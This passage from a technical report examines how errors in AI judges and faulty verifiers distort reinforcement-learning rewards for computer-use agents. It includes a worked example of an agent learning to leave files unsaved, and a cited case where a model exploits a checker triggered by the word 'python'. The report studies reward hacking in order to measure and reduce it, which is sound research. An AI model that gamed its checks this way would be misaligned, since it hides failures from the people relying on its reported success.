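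Mixing different models helps more, but the gain is limited because the models still share errors. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) found an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten different judges, so the ten provide about as much information as 3.5 independent judges. In up to 28% of their comparisons, one system seemed significantly better only because the analysis ignored these shared errors. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports that a panel of nine did no better than its best single member.

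Screenshot judges have an additional reason to make the same mistakes, because they all lack the same evidence.

Judging each run several times and accepting it only if every verdict is a success can reduce false positives. According to *Reinforcement Learning in GUI Agents* (2026), a system called ZeroGUI does this and accepts far fewer failures. The rule removes failures that the judge accepts only some of the time, but it also rejects more successes and still lets through failures that the judge accepts every time.

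### What does an agent learn from a false positive?

GRPO, a common reinforcement learning method, compares each of the agent's attempts at a task with its other attempts at the same task:

advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group

Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. In a hypothetical group of eight attempts at a spreadsheet task, the judge sees only the screen, while the state check reads the file as the agent left it.

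| Attempts | What happened | Advantage with the judge | Advantage with the state check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Edited correctly and saved | +0.77 | +1.29 |
| 2 | Edited correctly, not saved | +0.77 | −0.77 |
| 3 | Visibly wrong edit | −1.29 | −0.77 |

The judge gives the same reward whether or not the agent saves the file, so training discourages visible mistakes but encourages saving and not saving equally. If the ratio of saving to not saving stays at three to two, the agent ends up with a measured success rate of 100% and a true one of 60%. Every attempt then gets the same reward, so all the advantages are zero and learning stops.

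The judge's false-positive rate has also risen, from two of the five failures at the start to all of them at the end. An evaluator who corrected the final score with the rate measured before training would get the wrong answer.

Random errors do much less damage than systematic ones. Suppose a judge has a 45% chance of accepting any failed run and a 76% chance of accepting any successful one. Every kind of failure then earns an average reward of 0.45 and success earns 0.76, so training still favours success. But if a judge with the same overall rates always accepts one kind of failure and never accepts the others, the agent can earn the full reward by learning to fail in that one way.

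Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, surveyed 58 studies of faulty rewards, mostly in mathematics and programming, and found this difference repeatedly. In one study, a model trained with the rewards reversed for 40% of the questions still reached 72% on a mathematics test, compared with 76% with correct rewards. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) reports similar resilience in programming tasks. With random false negatives at 5%, raising the random false-positive rate from 5% to 50% lowered the best score only from 0.892 to 0.878.

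When the model could trigger the error, the results were much worse. In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi describe, a checker for arithmetic problems accepted any answer containing the word "python". The model's final accuracy was 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under a correct checker. When another trigger worked only half the time, the model did not learn to use it. A computer-use agent would not need a strange word to trigger errors, since it reaches finished-looking screens in its normal work.

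Wang and colleagues provide some direct evidence from computer use. They trained a 7-billion-parameter phone agent with GRPO on the easier AndroidWorld tasks. They repeated the training with four sources of reward and tested each agent with AndroidWorld's own state checks.

| Source of reward | Accuracy of the reward | Best success rate, easy tasks | Best success rate, all 116 tasks | Final success rate, all 116 tasks |
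|---|---|---|---|---|
| State checks | 94.6% | 54.6% | 36.8% | 36.8% |
| GPT-5-mini judge | 92.2% | 45.4% | 30.2% | 30.2% |
| GPT-5.2 judge | 88.8% | 42.6% | 27.9% | 25.9% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B judge | 88.8% | 39.9% | 26.4% | 25.9% |

A more accurate reward produced a better agent. The state checks have an advantage in this comparison because they also scored the agents, so Wang and colleagues treat that result as an upper limit.

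The GPT-5.2 and Qwen judges were equally accurate, but GPT-5.2 had a precision of 93.7% and Qwen 80.2%. The agent trained on GPT-5.2's verdicts scored 2.7 points higher on the easy tasks, as one would expect if false positives do more harm than false negatives. But this compares the best saved version of each agent. At the end of training, the two agents were tied on the full set of tasks, so Wang and colleagues call the result suggestive rather than conclusive. The computing time they report also implies only one training run per reward source, and a second run could easily change the result by a few points.

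Noisy verdicts can still be useful for training. Sumyk and Kosovan (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Computer-Use Agents with Autonomous Evaluation*, trained a desktop agent on the verdicts of a small model that saw only the final screenshot. The agent's success rate rose by an average of 7.5 points across macOS, Windows and Linux benchmarks.

They also tried correcting each reward with the inverted formula, replacing the verdict (1 or 0) with (verdict − FPR)/J. With a false positive rate of 45% and a false negative rate of 24%, an accepted run would earn 1.77 and a rejected one −1.45, so that on average successes earn 1 and failures earn 0. In the experiments, this correction raised the average gain to 12.6 points.

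The correction gives every accepted run the same reward, whether or not the file was saved. The extra gain probably came from the size of the rewards and the penalty for rejected runs, which can affect how well the training algorithm works. Sumyk and Kosovan also warn that the judge's error rates may change as the agent improves, which would make the correction less accurate.

Occasionally using a reliable checker can limit the damage. In the arithmetic experiments, using a correct checker on every tenth training step was enough when the faulty one had only stalled progress. When the faulty checker had made accuracy collapse, the researchers needed the correct one on every second step, and the model still kept producing the trigger.
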